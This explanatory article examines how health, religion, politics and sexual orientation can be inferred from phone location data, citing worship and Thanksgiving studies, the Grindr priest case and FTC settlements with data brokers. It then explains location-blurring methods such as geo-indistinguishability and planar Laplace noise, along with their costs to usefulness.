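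Language models also give reasons that anyone can read. If a model writes that Ruth must have a child because she goes to a school every morning, a friend who knows she teaches there can reject the conclusion. But the reasons can also make a wrong guess more persuasive, and they may have little to do with the accuracy of the answer. When Xie and colleagues removed the stage that lists facts, accuracy on income fell from 29.3% to 28.9%. Removing the stage that describes habits lowered it to 29.0%.

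Few real datasets contain both people's movements and their true personal details, and language models do not supply the missing records. *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (2026) partly gets round this by using the overall make-up and movements of each region's population to train a program that generates realistic traces. But checking the results still required real traces linked to the demographics of the people who made them.

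An adversary who buys traces from a broker usually can't make such a check. At HiCoTraj's accuracy on income, an adversary who labelled 10,000 people would get about 7,000 wrong. The model's confidence scores might help find the errors, but Xie and colleagues do not report whether its more confident answers were right more often.

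## How far can health, religion and politics be read from location?

Suppose a broker has correctly matched Ruth's Tuesday stop to the clinic. An analyst could use the visit to help estimate how many people attend such clinics, or someone could use it to label Ruth as a patient. The estimate can be accurate even when many of the individual labels behind it are wrong, so evidence for the estimate isn't enough to show that Ruth is a patient. The label could harm her whether or not it is true, so a claim about harm also needs its own evidence.

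### Health: who else is at the clinic?

Someone at a specialist clinic may be there for a job, a delivery or a relative's appointment rather than as a patient. In an invented example, phone data shows 1,000 devices in or next to a clinic in one month, and patients carry 300 of them. An analyst first keeps the devices that stayed for 20 to 90 minutes, then narrows these to the ones that came two to five times that month.

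| Who carries the device | All devices | Stayed 20 to 90 minutes | Also came two to five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Companions | 150 | 120 | 48 |
| Staff | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Couriers and repairers | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Neighbours and café customers | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 | 190 |
| Share who are patients | 30% | 51% | 63% |

The two filters double the share of patients, but they also discard 180 of the 300 patients, including many who had only one appointment. The limits on visit length remove most of the staff, who are there all day, and most of the couriers, who leave within minutes. Companions are much harder to remove, because someone who drives a patient to every appointment and waits leaves almost the same trace. They account for 48 of the 70 remaining mistakes. Looking for devices that arrive together would reveal the pairs, but not which person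 is ill.

The share of devices that belong to patients also depends on the clinic's surroundings. If the clinic stood on a country road with no neighbours or café, patients would make up 50% of the devices at the start and 71% after both filters. A patient label may not reveal an illness, however. If the clinic treats several conditions and half its patients have the one the analyst is looking for, only about 32% of the 190 have it.

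These errors affect group estimates less. If the mix of visitors stays the same, a 20% rise in the filtered count suggests about 20% more patients, although the analyst still can't identify them.

In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) considered using jail visits as a sign of criminal behaviour but dropped the idea. Jails typically take people's phones on entry, and the data did not separate people under arrest from police officers, lawyers, staff and visitors.

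### Religion: what phones show about worship

Pope's study gives unusually detailed evidence on religion. It used phone location records from April 2019 to February 2020, supplied by Veraset, a company that turns phone positions into lists of visits. Most phones appeared too rarely to be useful, so Pope kept the 2.1 million that recorded at least one visit on 325 of the 335 days.

Research assistants sorted places of worship by religion. Pope counted only visits on each religion's main day of worship, such as Friday for Muslims and Sunday for most Christians, to exclude trips for preschool or choir practice. He then assigned each phone to the religion whose buildings it had visited most often. The table compares the results with a Pew Research survey and with a count that included visits on any day.

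| Attendance | Phones, main worship day | Phones, any day | What people told Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 73% | Nearly everyone | 46% |
| At least monthly | 21% | 39% | 30% |
| Weekly | 5% | 9% | 22% |

Pope counted someone as a weekly attender if they went in at least 36 of 47 weeks. The gap between 5% and 22% suggests that many people exaggerate how often they attend. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) describes a 1990s study with a similar result. The study used churches' attendance records and counts of cars in their car parks, and found that half the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably weren't.

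Phone data also miss some worshippers. Lyman Stone, a critic, argued that the study could not give a valid national total because people leave their phones at home and coverage inside churches may be poor. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, Pope (2024) agreed that these problems exist but thought them smaller than Stone did, and pointed out that surveys also have biases. In his survey of about 5,000 people, 87% of those who attended services said they always or almost always took their phone.

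Pope also tested the phone data on events with known attendance. It predicted an average baseball crowd of 30,364, almost exactly the actual 30,313. But it predicted 12,532 people at basketball games that drew 17,874, about 30% too few. One reason was that the data sometimes recorded fans as visiting a bar inside the arena.

The weekly figure is especially sensitive to missed visits. If the data missed churchgoers as often as it missed basketball fans, someone who attended all 47 weeks would appear in about 33 of them and wouldn't count as a weekly attender. In a government survey that asks people what they did the day before, which leaves less room for exaggeration, attendance was 19% on a typical Sunday, compared with 14% for a whole week in the phone data. The true share of weekly attenders could therefore be well above 5%, though probably still below the 22% that people report.

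### Why a good average can give bad labels

The map behind Pope's data contained about 228,000 places of worship, while the United States had around 380,000. Pope used a later, fuller map to estimate how many visits were missing for each religion, then raised the totals accordingly. This can correct a national estimate but not an individual's record. If Ruth's church was missing from the map, she would still appear never to attend.

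A single visit was also enough to label someone, so a person whose only visit all year was to a Sunday christening at a Catholic church would count as Catholic. This is one reason more people appear to worship at least once a year in the phone data than in the survey, where people were told to leave out weddings and funerals.

An adversary who wanted more reliable labels could require 36 visits to a place of worship. That would exclude wedding guests, but it would leave 95% of people without a label and still include a paid organist who doesn't share the faith. The errors also differ by religion. Orthodox Jews who observe the Sabbath don't use phones that day, so the people whose religion most affects their routine can be the hardest to detect.

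The timing and length of visits can also hint at religion. Visits to mosques peaked at 1 p.m. on Fridays and lasted 51 minutes on average. Visits by Latter-day Saints lasted 115 minutes and began at three regular times on Sunday mornings, whereas Buddhists came at irregular times. A weekly 50-minute stop at Friday lunchtime might therefore suggest that someone is Muslim even when the location data is too imprecise to identify a mosque, though it could also be a weekly lunch with a friend.

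A real difference between groups can be little help in judging an individual member. About 2% of people who never attended worship went to a strip club during the study, compared with 0.9% of weekly attenders. Since 98% of one group and more than 99% of the other stayed away, not going to strip clubs is almost no evidence that someone is religious.

### Politics: the crowd and the neighbourhood

A phone's presence at a party meeting or protest is fairly direct evidence of its owner's political interest but less direct evidence of their opinions, because journalists, police, counter-protesters and people who live on the route are there too. Going to several events for the same cause is stronger evidence, since a resident would be near only the events on their own street.

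According to the FTC, the data broker Mobilewalla produced a report in June 2020 on people who had protested over the death of George Floyd, covering their racial backgrounds and whether they lived in the cities where they protested. A phone's overnight location indicates where its owner lives much more reliably than it indicates their race, because people of different races live in the same streets.

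An adversary can also guess how someone votes from where they live, without seeing them at any political event. Chen and Rohla (2017), in *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties*, used phone data to study whether political differences shortened Thanksgiving dinners after the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each phone owner's home from the phone's locations between 1 and 4 a.m. over three weeks, then looked up how the owner's precinct, the small area where votes are counted, had voted. If a precinct cast 150 votes for Hillary Clinton and 50 for Donald Trump, they treated each resident as 75% likely to have voted for Clinton.

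Added up across the country, these probabilities gave Clinton 51.6% of the votes for the two main parties, compared with her actual 51.1%. They were within one percentage point of the true result in 33 states and within five in every state. This shows that the phones came from a politically representative mix of places, but not that the method can tell how any one person voted, since it gives everyone in a precinct the same probability. If Ruth lived in the precinct in the example and had voted, guessing Clinton would be right 75% of the time. In a precinct split 55 to 45, the best guess would be right only 55% of the time.

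To study dinners, Chen and Rohla calculated the probability that a traveller and their host had voted for different candidates:

mismatch = Pᵢ(1 − Pⱼ) + (1 − Pᵢ)Pⱼ

Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the Democratic shares of the vote in the two home precincts. If the traveller's precinct voted 75% for Clinton and the host's voted 25% for her, the mismatch is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Two people from precincts this different still have a 37.5% chance of having voted the same way.

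The study covered nearly 643,000 dinners. To separate politics from distance and wealth, it compared people who lived in the same area and travelled to the same destination area. Dinners lasted 257 minutes on average, and were about 30 to 50 minutes shorter when the people had probably voted differently. The effect was larger for travellers from places with heavy political advertising in 2016. Those places had shown no such pattern in 2015, before the adverts ran.

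The 30 to 50 minutes is the estimated difference between a pair of diners who certainly voted alike (a mismatch of 0) and a pair who certainly didn't (a mismatch of 1). Most real pairs were in between, with an average mismatch of 0.44 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.10. If the full effect is 45 minutes, a dinner with a mismatch of 0.54 would be about nine minutes shorter than one with a mismatch of 0.34. Dinner lengths had a standard deviation of 162 minutes, so an early departure reveals almost nothing about one guest's politics. The effect is detectable only as an average over hundreds of thousands of dinners.

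Scientific American's *Thanksgiving Dinner May End Sooner If Guests Pass the Gravy* reports that some critics said an election year differs from the year before in many ways, which Chen and Rohla accepted. Others saw the use of phone data as an invasion of privacy. The researchers replied that the data was anonymous and that users had to give the apps permission. But their method began by finding where each phone was overnight, which is also the usual first step in linking a location trace to a name.

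### Sexual orientation: an app and a set of addresses

In July 2021, the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned shortly before a Catholic news site, The Pillar, published a report about him. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top U.S. Catholic church official resigns after cellphone data used to track* (2021), The Pillar had obtained app data covering two 26-week periods between 2018 and 2020. It linked him to a device that had sent signals from the gay dating app Grindr almost daily from his office, a residence owned by the conference, and conference meetings in other cities. The Pillar hired a data consulting firm to authenticate the data and did not name the vendor.

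The location data linked the device to him, because few other people would have been at the same office, residence and meetings. The claim about his private life came mainly from the app. Location data that showed only visits to gay bars would be weaker evidence, because staff and straight friends go there too.

The bishops' conference described the allegations as "possible improper behavior" and said he had resigned to avoid becoming a distraction. He later sued Grindr, saying the leak had destroyed his reputation, according to National Catholic Register's *Priest Sues Gay Hookup App Grindr Over Data Leak*. In April 2025, a Los Angeles judge sent the dispute to an arbitrator instead of a jury, according to *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025).

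Other priests have faced similar searches. Axios' *Denver-based Catholic nonprofit bought LGBTQ dating and hookup app data* (2023) relays a Washington Post report that a group called Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal spent $4 million on data to identify priests who used such apps, then shared information with bishops. The group said it wanted to find weaknesses in how the Church trains priests, but two people with first-hand knowledge of the project called it spying.

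### The market in sensitive visits

Advertisers can buy labels like these ready-made. Brokers group phones into audience segments, which are lists of devices whose owners supposedly share a characteristic. A broker can build a segment by drawing a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around a building and listing every device that enters it.

Mobilewalla got some of its data from the auctions that decide which advert appears in an app. Each auction sends details of the phone to possible bidders, and the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept those details even when it lost the auction. Between January 2018 and June 2020, it collected precise locations linked to more than 500 million advertising identifiers. It also used visits to pregnancy centres to build advertising audiences of pregnant women. Based on the clinic calculation, some of the women in these audiences would have been staff or patients'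 friends.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC targets Mobilewalla over use of real-time bidding location data* reports that Mobilewalla also allegedly drew geofences around healthcare facilities and their employees' homes to help with recruitment. In an email quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*, the company's chief executive said it could find people's homes more accurately than its competitors because it could afford to keep longer location histories.

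According to the FTC, Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices. The average of about 17 per device is enough to show several stops. Gravy advertised its data as precise to about one metre, according to Holland & Knight (2024), but phones are rarely that accurate even in the open, so Gravy probably overstated the precision of many positions.

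The FTC alleged that Kochava, a third broker, linked locations to names, email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). A buyer of such data would not need to re-identify anyone. Kochava's records also included income, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026).

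The FTC reached settlements with all three:

| Company | Main restriction | Progress of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | No sale or use of sensitive location data, except in limited national security and law enforcement cases | Final in January 2025 |
| Mobilewalla | No sale or use of sensitive location data, and no keeping auction data for other purposes | Announced in December 2024 as a proposed order |
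| Kochava and its subsidiary | No sale of sensitive location data unless the person expressly consents and the data provides a service they asked for | Filed in court on 4 May 2026 |

The FTC (2025) announced that the Gravy order was final. Sources differ on whether the Kochava order is final. On 3 June 2026, Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still described it as proposed, while the Yale Journal on Regulation describes it as finalised in May. The FTC also settled with X-Mode, which it had accused in January 2024 of selling raw location data.

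None of the three companies in the table publicly accepted the allegations. Mobilewalla denied wrongdoing, and Kochava neither admitted nor denied the claims, according to Willkie (2026). Gravy said on its website that it made sure data from sensitive locations "is not used, shared, or resold", according to Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers*, published when the FTC announced its case.

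The commissioners disagreed about which places are sensitive. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans, said that attendance at public protests cannot be considered sensitive information (Godoy, 2024, *FTC Settles With Data Brokers That Sold Political, Pregnancy Info*). The FTC's summary of the Mobilewalla order nevertheless lists political gatherings, along with clinics, religious organisations, union offices and LGBTQ-related locations. Someone in a crowd of thousands usually doesn't expect a company to record their phone and follow it home, even though Ferguson has a point that people protest in order to be seen.

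The Gravy and Mobilewalla orders each require the company to list sensitive places and keep visits to them out of its products. This protects only visits to places on the list, and a filter built from the map in Pope's study would have missed about 150,000 places of worship. Even a complete list would not prevent someone from guessing a person's vote from their home precinct, because that method doesn't use visits to sensitive places.

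Researchers use the same kind of data for work with obvious public value. Monreale and Pellungrini mention planning relief after natural disasters and tracking how movement affected the spread of Covid-19. Pope's weekly totals could help religions that don't keep detailed attendance records. These projects publish averages, so errors in individual labels matter less than they would on a broker's list. But calculating the averages can still require detailed traces of people's movements. Pope's data typically covered 18 to 20 hours of each person's day.

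### When the label is wrong

An advertiser can tolerate many mistakes. If it buys the list of 190 devices left after filtering at the invented clinic, 37% of its adverts go to people who aren't patients, but that may still be much better than advertising to everyone. For the 70 people wrongly labelled as patients, the harm depends on who else sees the label. An employer who believes that Ruth is seriously ill may pass her over for promotion, and she would lose the same salary whether she was at the clinic as a patient or with her mother.

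The FTC's complaints list stigma, discrimination, violence and emotional distress among the possible harms. The Yale Journal on Regulation adds stalking and job loss. The FTC's announcements describe these as risks the companies exposed people to, and give no count of people who suffered them. The Catholic official's resignation is better evidence that harm happens, but it is one case, involving a public figure whom a news site had chosen to investigate.

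Visits missing from location data can also lead to a false accusation. A strict congregation that checked phone data might conclude that a member had stopped coming to worship, when she had only left her phone at home.

Correcting a false label can require another disclosure. If Ruth tells her employer that she was at the clinic with her mother, she corrects the label but reveals her mother's illness. She would also have to know the label exists. According to the FTC, most people in Mobilewalla's data did not know the company was collecting it.

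## How does blurring a location protect it?

A broker could not have matched Ruth's Tuesday stop to the clinic if her phone had given her location only to within a kilometre or two. Deliberately making a location less exact in this way is called obfuscation. A phone can do it before an app receives the position, or a company can do it to a whole collection of traces before publishing them. Primault and colleagues point out that obfuscation is harder on the phone, which has only its own user's current and past locations, while the company can look at everyone's complete movements first.

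### Rounding, crowds, gaps and decoys

The simplest method is to round the location to a grid, as Tinder does with its one-mile squares. A hundred reports from Ruth's flat reveal no more than a single report would, because they all give the centre of the same square. The method is weakest at the edges, because Ruth must be on the line between two squares when the report switches from one to the other. If only one road crosses that line nearby, the adversary knows exactly where she is at that moment. The grid also gives less protection in the country, where a square may hold a single farmhouse, than in a city, where a square of the same size may hold thousands of people.

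k-anonymity counts people instead of metres. The system enlarges the reported area until it contains at least k users, so that nobody can tell which of them sent a request. But concealing who sent a request is different from concealing where they are. Suppose k is 20 and Ruth is in a hospital where 300 people use the same app. The smallest area with 20 users might be one wing of the building. An adversary can't tell which of the 20 sent the request, but all of them are in the hospital, so anyone who knows that Ruth is among them knows that she is there too. Raising k to 200 would not help, because those 200 people could all be in the same hospital. Monreale and Pellungrini call this a homogeneity attack.

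A designer could require the blurred area to include several kinds of place, such as a hospital, a school and some shops, but at three in the morning only the hospital is open, so an adversary could guess that the user is there. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) that nobody can prove such a system private without making assumptions about what the adversary already knows. Many of these systems also need a central server that knows every user's exact position.

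Suppression leaves out sensitive places. But if Ruth's phone stops reporting near the clinic, her trace ends at 1.50 every Tuesday and resumes at 2.34, and the gap is a clue. Primault and colleagues describe a study of San Francisco taxis that looked for places where a driver's GPS was off for a long time, such as two hours. It found a plausible home, to within a small neighbourhood, for 20 of 90 drivers. A phone can make gaps less informative by also leaving out some ordinary stops.

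Ruth's phone can send her real position along with, say, four decoys, and ignore the answers for the decoys. This works only if all five positions look equally likely. An adversary can rule out a decoy in the middle of a river or in a closed shop. If Ruth sends several requests while driving across town, her real positions follow a route, while carelessly chosen decoys jump about.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the adversary

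Random noise moves the reported position by an unpredictable amount. Andrés and colleagues set out a guarantee for such noise, geo-indistinguishability, under which nearby true locations produce almost equally likely reported locations. For any two places x and x′, and any set of possible reports Z, it requires

Pr(report in Z, if the person is at x) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr(report in Z, if the person is at x′)

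Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two places, and ε sets how quickly the protection weakens as that distance grows. A smaller ε gives more privacy. ε is measured per unit of distance, so its value is meaningless without the unit. For example, 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre.

Andrés and colleagues use an example in which ε is ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre. A report can then be at most four times as likely from one place as from another 200 metres away. If an adversary first thought two places equally likely, a single report could change that belief by no more than this:

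| Distance between the places | Greatest ratio between their probabilities | Most the adversary can then believe in either |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 1.15 | 53% |
| 100 metres | 2 | 67% |
| 200 metres | 4 | 80% |
| 400 metres | 16 | 94% |
| 1 kilometre | 1,024 | 99.9% |

If the café is 20 metres from the clinic, one report reveals almost nothing about which of them Ruth is in, but it may well reveal that she is not at the supermarket a kilometre away. This is deliberate, because a service needs her approximate location to recommend a nearby restaurant.

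The guarantee limits how much an adversary learns from the report, whatever they knew beforehand, but they may still find Ruth. An adversary who was already 95% sure that she was at the clinic can remain so. Even a rough position can be enough to locate someone when combined with other knowledge. Andrés and colleagues describe an adversary who knows that a person is at an airport but not which one. Any report accurate enough to show the city also shows the airport. Similarly, if Ruth's ex knows that she attends one of two clinics 5 km apart, a noisy report will almost certainly show him which.

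### Drawing the noise

To meet the definition, Andrés and colleagues use planar Laplace noise. If the true location is x, the probability density of reporting a point z is

(ε² / 2π) · exp(−ε · d(x, z))

The density is highest at the true location and falls by the same proportion with each metre away from it. For any report z, the density from x divided by the density from x′ is exp(ε · (d(x′, z) − d(x, z))). The difference between two sides of a triangle can't exceed the third side, so this ratio can't exceed exp(ε · d(x, x′)), as the guarantee requires. Adding separate Laplace noise to the north–south and east–west coordinates would not meet the same definition.

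To produce a report, the phone picks a direction at random and then a distance. The probability that the distance is at most r is

C(r) = 1 − (1 + εr) · e^(−εr)

The phone picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the r for which C(r) equals it. With ε = ln 4 / 200 metres, a draw of 0.5 gives 242 metres and a draw of 0.95 gives about 684 metres, so 95% of reports fall within 684 metres of the true location. The average displacement is 2/ε, or about 289 metres. Very small displacements are uncommon even though the density peaks at the true location, because there is little ground within a few metres of a point and much more in a ring 150 metres out.

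Ruth can still use such a report to find restaurants within 300 metres. Her phone requests everything within 990 metres of the false position, then discards results more than 300 metres from the real one. This wider search covers the whole area she wants about 95% of the time, but uses some extra data. The phone must not widen the search when the noise happens to be large, because the size of the search would then reveal how far the false position is from the real one.

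In tests with the same average displacement, Andrés and colleagues found that planar Laplace noise protected users better than reporting fixed zones of a grid. The guarantee holds whatever the adversary knows, but a method designed around one particular adversary's knowledge could protect users even better against that adversary. Its designer would have to know what the adversary knew.

### Why repeated reports undo the noise

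Suppose Ruth's phone reports her position once a night from her flat, with fresh noise each time. In each direction, north–south and east–west, one report has a standard deviation of √3/ε, or about 250 metres. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of n reports has a standard deviation of 250/√n metres:

| Nights averaged | Typical error in each direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 metres |
| 4 | 125 metres |
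| 25 | 50 metres |
| 100 | 25 metres |

After 100 nights, the adversary can narrow Ruth's home down to one building or a handful, even though every report met the guarantee.

GeoClue, which supplies locations to programs on Linux computers, has had this flaw. When a program asked only for the user's city, GeoClue fetched the precise position and added a random offset, according to a bug report, *Adding random offsets to precise location doesn't reduce accuracy given repeated observations*. Another report, *WiFi location scrambling could hide the location better*, explains that the software changed only the latitude, and only to one of six values. Anyone who had seen the highest and lowest values could find the true position halfway between them. The second report proposed rounding the location to a grid instead.

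The formal guarantee also weakens as reports accumulate. If a person makes n reports with independent noise, each with a privacy level of ε, the reports together guarantee only a level of nε. For two places 200 metres apart, one report can change the adversary's odds by a factor of four, and ten reports by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Researchers therefore speak of a privacy budget, a total ε of which each new report uses up a part.

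Dividing a small privacy budget among many reports soon makes each one too inaccurate for most services. If the total for 100 nights had to stay at ln 4 per 200 metres, each night's report could use only a hundredth of that, and the average displacement would grow from 289 metres to about 29 km.

A better remedy is for the phone to draw the noise for Ruth's flat once, save the resulting position and send it every night. The adversary then gets the same false position 100 times, so averaging doesn't help, and the phone uses the privacy budget for her home only once.

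Reusing the same blurred position also leaks information. The repeated position shows how often Ruth returns to a place, and it is distinctive enough that it could be used to link her sightings. The phone also needs a rule for what counts as the same place. If it draws new noise for the pharmacy next to the clinic, the adversary gets two reports from almost the same spot. The same happens if two apps each receive a differently blurred version of Ruth's home location and their makers sell the data to one broker.

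### Correcting a trace with roads, habits and timing

Noise can put Ruth's reported position in a lake or on a railway line while she is driving. An adversary with a map rules out those positions and looks for a route that fits the whole series of reports. If the reported positions lie on both sides of the only road through a valley, she was probably on the road, and her speed between earlier and later reports narrows down how far along it she was.

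*Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) adapts the guarantee to road networks by measuring distance along the roads instead of in a straight line. Two points on opposite banks of a river may be 50 metres apart on the map but several kilometres apart by car, so a method for drivers should treat them as far apart.

Habits and timing help an adversary locate Ruth when she is standing still. Suppose a noisy report at two o'clock lies 300 metres from the clinic and 500 metres from a gym. With the same ε as before, the report is four times as likely if she is at the clinic as if she is at the gym. From her past movements, the adversary had thought the gym four times as likely as the clinic, so each now has a probability of 50%. If she stayed for 40 minutes, and visits of that length are three times as common at the clinic as at the gym, the probability that she is at the clinic rises to 75%.

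This doesn't break the guarantee, because much of the evidence came from outside the report. Sometimes timing alone is enough to infer something about a person. Primault and colleagues cite a project that compared the hours when taxi drivers were inactive with the five daily Muslim prayer times to pick out drivers who might be Muslim. The inference relied on when the drivers stopped, so moving each stop by 300 metres would not have changed it.

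### Protecting a whole trace

Andrés and colleagues adapted differential privacy, an older idea that concerns results calculated from many people's data. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. In this definition, ε is a plain number, not an amount per metre.

When the data for each person is a complete trace, the promise covers everything in it. Someone who sees the published results can barely tell whether Ruth's month of home, work and clinic visits was included, even if they know everyone else's movements. Simple totals do not offer this protection. Primault and colleagues describe research in which a program used counts of the people in each area to work out whether a particular person's movements were included. Its AUC reached 0.83 or a perfect 1.0, depending on how much the adversary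 knew beforehand.

Hiding a person's whole trace takes much more noise than hiding one sighting. Suppose a city publishes the number of people in each district every hour for 30 days. One sighting of Ruth affects one count, so the city can hide it with ε = 1 by adding noise with an average size of about one person. Her whole trace can affect 720 counts, one for each hour. To hide all of it at the same ε with the same kind of noise, the city must raise or lower every count by an average of about 720 people. That is an error of about 7% in a district of 10,000 people, but it is more than twice the population of a village of 300.

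The city could reduce the noise to an average of 50 people by using at most 50 of each person's hours, but it would then undercount and have to correct for that. It could also publish daily figures instead of hourly ones. Some results are unsuitable for adding noise, however the city arranges them. Andrés and colleagues give the example of averaging the positions of five people who could be anywhere in the world. If one of them moved from London to Sydney, the average would shift by thousands of kilometres, so the noise needed to hide the move would make the answer useless.

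This is also why differential privacy in its usual form can't protect one person's request for a nearby restaurant. It would require the location she reports to be almost equally likely wherever in the world she was.

Even the promise for a whole trace has limits. If published figures show that almost everyone who parks on a certain road on Tuesday afternoons goes to the clinic, anyone who sees Ruth's car there can infer that she probably does too, whether or not her trace was in the data. Ruth also has to trust the city with her exact trace, which it needs to calculate its totals, whereas her phone can add planar Laplace noise before anyone else receives her position.

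### What phones offer now

iPhones and Android phones both let users give an app an approximate location instead of a precise one. Neither maker relies on random noise alone.

Apple's *What's new in location*, a 2020 talk for app developers, introduced the iPhone's way of blurring a location. The phone places the user in one of a set of fixed regions and gives the app a circle that contains the true position. The circle's radius is typically about 5 km, but it can be a couple of kilometres in dense cities and 10 km or a bit more in the countryside. Apple told developers that it avoided simply adding noise to the true location because someone could work backwards from the result. The phone recalculates the region only about four times an hour, which also makes it harder for an app to tell exactly when someone crosses a boundary.

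Blurring a location still leaves the times of visits exact. In Apple's example, an app with precise access records that someone arrived at Apple's headquarters at 10.08, while one with approximate access records that they arrived somewhere in the city of Cupertino, also at 10.08. A record of Ruth's visits made this way would not show which clinic she went to, but it could still show a regular Tuesday appointment.

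Android combines rounding with noise, for reasons given in the comments of *LocationFudger.java* from Android 5.1. The phone first shifts the position by a random offset, so that an app can't detect when the user crosses the edge of a grid square. It then rounds the result to the grid, which provides most of the protection. The offset changes very slowly. An app could average it out near an edge if it changed with every report, but a fixed offset would let any app that worked it out detect crossings again.

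Until recently, the grid squares were 2 km wide everywhere. In *Redefining Location Privacy*, Clifford and Rulhania (2026) announced that Android 17 would replace them with areas that are larger where fewer people live, because a 2 km square in the countryside might contain only a handful of users. This uses the idea behind k-anonymity without needing to know where everyone is at that moment. It also has the same weakness, since a large area can still contain only one place that anyone would visit. Barman's new code, in *Coarse locations based on population density*, keeps the random offset and then reports the centre of the area. If the phone has no population data yet, it uses the old grid.

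According to Android Developers' *Request location permissions*, approximate location is accurate to within about 3 square kilometres, and precise location usually to within about 50 metres. If the user chooses approximate, the app gets only that, even if it requested precise location.

Android 17 also has a button that gives an app the precise location for one session. It suits someone who wants to find a cash machine without being tracked afterwards. According to Google's *Minimum Scope*, apps designed for Android 17 must use the button if they need a precise location only for one-off tasks. Google expected to start enforcing this in late October 2026.

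These settings limit what apps receive, but the mobile network can still estimate a phone's position from the masts it connects to. Apple added a setting to limit this in iOS 26.3, which MacRumors' *iOS 26.3 Adds Privacy Setting to Limit Carrier Location Tracking* (2026) reported in January. With the setting on, the network may learn only the neighbourhood instead of the street address. Apple's *Limit precise location from mobile networks* lists only three supported iPhones, the iPhone Air, 16e and 17e, and one iPad. EE, BT and Sky customers in the UK have it on by default, and people with a SIM from any other UK or EU network can switch it on. In the United States, Boost Mobile is the only network listed. The setting doesn't reduce the accuracy of the location that emergency services receive.

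## How much usefulness does blurring cost?

A weather app needs only Ruth's approximate town, while an ambulance crew needs to know which building she is in. The same blurring can therefore make one service useless without affecting another. In *Protecting Location Privacy*, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012) note that any position in the right city gives a good forecast, but a search for nearby places could return very different results for two positions a couple of kilometres apart. The table gives rough limits for six purposes.

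| Purpose | Error it can usually tolerate | What goes wrong beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Several kilometres | The forecast is for another town |
| Nearby search | A few hundred metres | The closest restaurants are missing |
| Navigation | About 10 metres | The driver gets directions for a parallel road |
| Emergency response | One building, ideally one floor | The crew searches the wrong address |
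| Traffic planning | Hundreds of metres for trips between districts, about 10 for a single junction | Planners count journeys on the wrong road |
| Epidemiology | Kilometres for spread between towns, a few metres for contact between two people | Infections appear to spread along the wrong routes |

Traffic planners and epidemiologists can often tolerate more error than an individual user because they work with totals. If noise moves 50 people out of a district and 50 others into it, the count is still right.

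For a single user, researchers usually measure utility loss as the average distance between the real and reported positions. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2019), in *Rethinking Location Privacy for Unknown Mobility Behaviors*, point out that it could also be measured as the extra metres someone walks to a restaurant, or the extra time or money a passenger spends on a shared ride. An average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one method always moves Ruth's pick-up point by 300 metres, while another moves it by 3 km one time in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Both have an average loss of 300 metres. She can walk 300 metres, but the second method would make her miss one ride in ten.

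### The price of a nearby search

In the earlier restaurant example, Ruth's phone had to search about 984 metres around the blurred position to have a 95% chance of covering the 300 metres around her. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the search covers (984 / 300)², or nearly eleven, times the area of the 300-metre circle.

If there are 100 restaurants per square kilometre, the phone receives about 304 entries instead of 28. At one kilobyte each, that is about 300 kilobytes, a negligible amount for a modern phone. More privacy or reliability requires a larger search area. Halving ε doubles the typical displacement and raises the search area to 31 times what it would be without blurring. Keeping the same ε but covering the whole area of interest 99% of the time, instead of 95%, raises it to about 18 times.

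A phone searching for nearby restaurants can make up for the noise because extra results do no harm, but a taxi driver can't because the car can wait in only one place.

### Choosing the least costly noise

Planar Laplace noise takes no account of where a person usually goes. A phone can often do better with a prior, which gives the probability of each place before anyone sees a report. Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, find the best noise for a given prior with a linear programme. This is a standard way to find the best values for a set of unknowns when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. The unknowns are k(x, z), the probability of reporting place z when the person is really at x:

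minimise Σ π(x) · k(x, z) · d(x, z)

subject to k(x, z) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · k(x′, z)

Here π(x) is the prior and d is distance, so the first line is the average utility loss. The second line is the geo-indistinguishability guarantee, which must hold for every pair of places and every possible report. The probabilities for each true place must also add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth uses an app only at a library and at the clinic 200 metres away, and makes 70% of her requests at the library. If ε is again ln 4 per 200 metres, the rule with the smallest average loss reports the true place 80% of the time and the other place 20% of the time. Its average loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40 metres. If she made 90% of her requests at the library, the best rule would always report the library. It would be wrong only for the 10% of requests from the clinic, so the average loss would fall to 20 metres.

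Shokri and colleagues had earlier solved the reverse problem. In their method, the user sets the largest average loss they will accept, and the linear programme maximises the adversary's expected error. The researchers assume that the adversary knows the user's habits and the rule for choosing reports, and makes the best possible guess. They found that, past a certain point, accepting more loss did not increase privacy. In the 90% example, an adversary who ignores the reports and always guesses the library is wrong by only 20 metres on average, however much noise the user adds.

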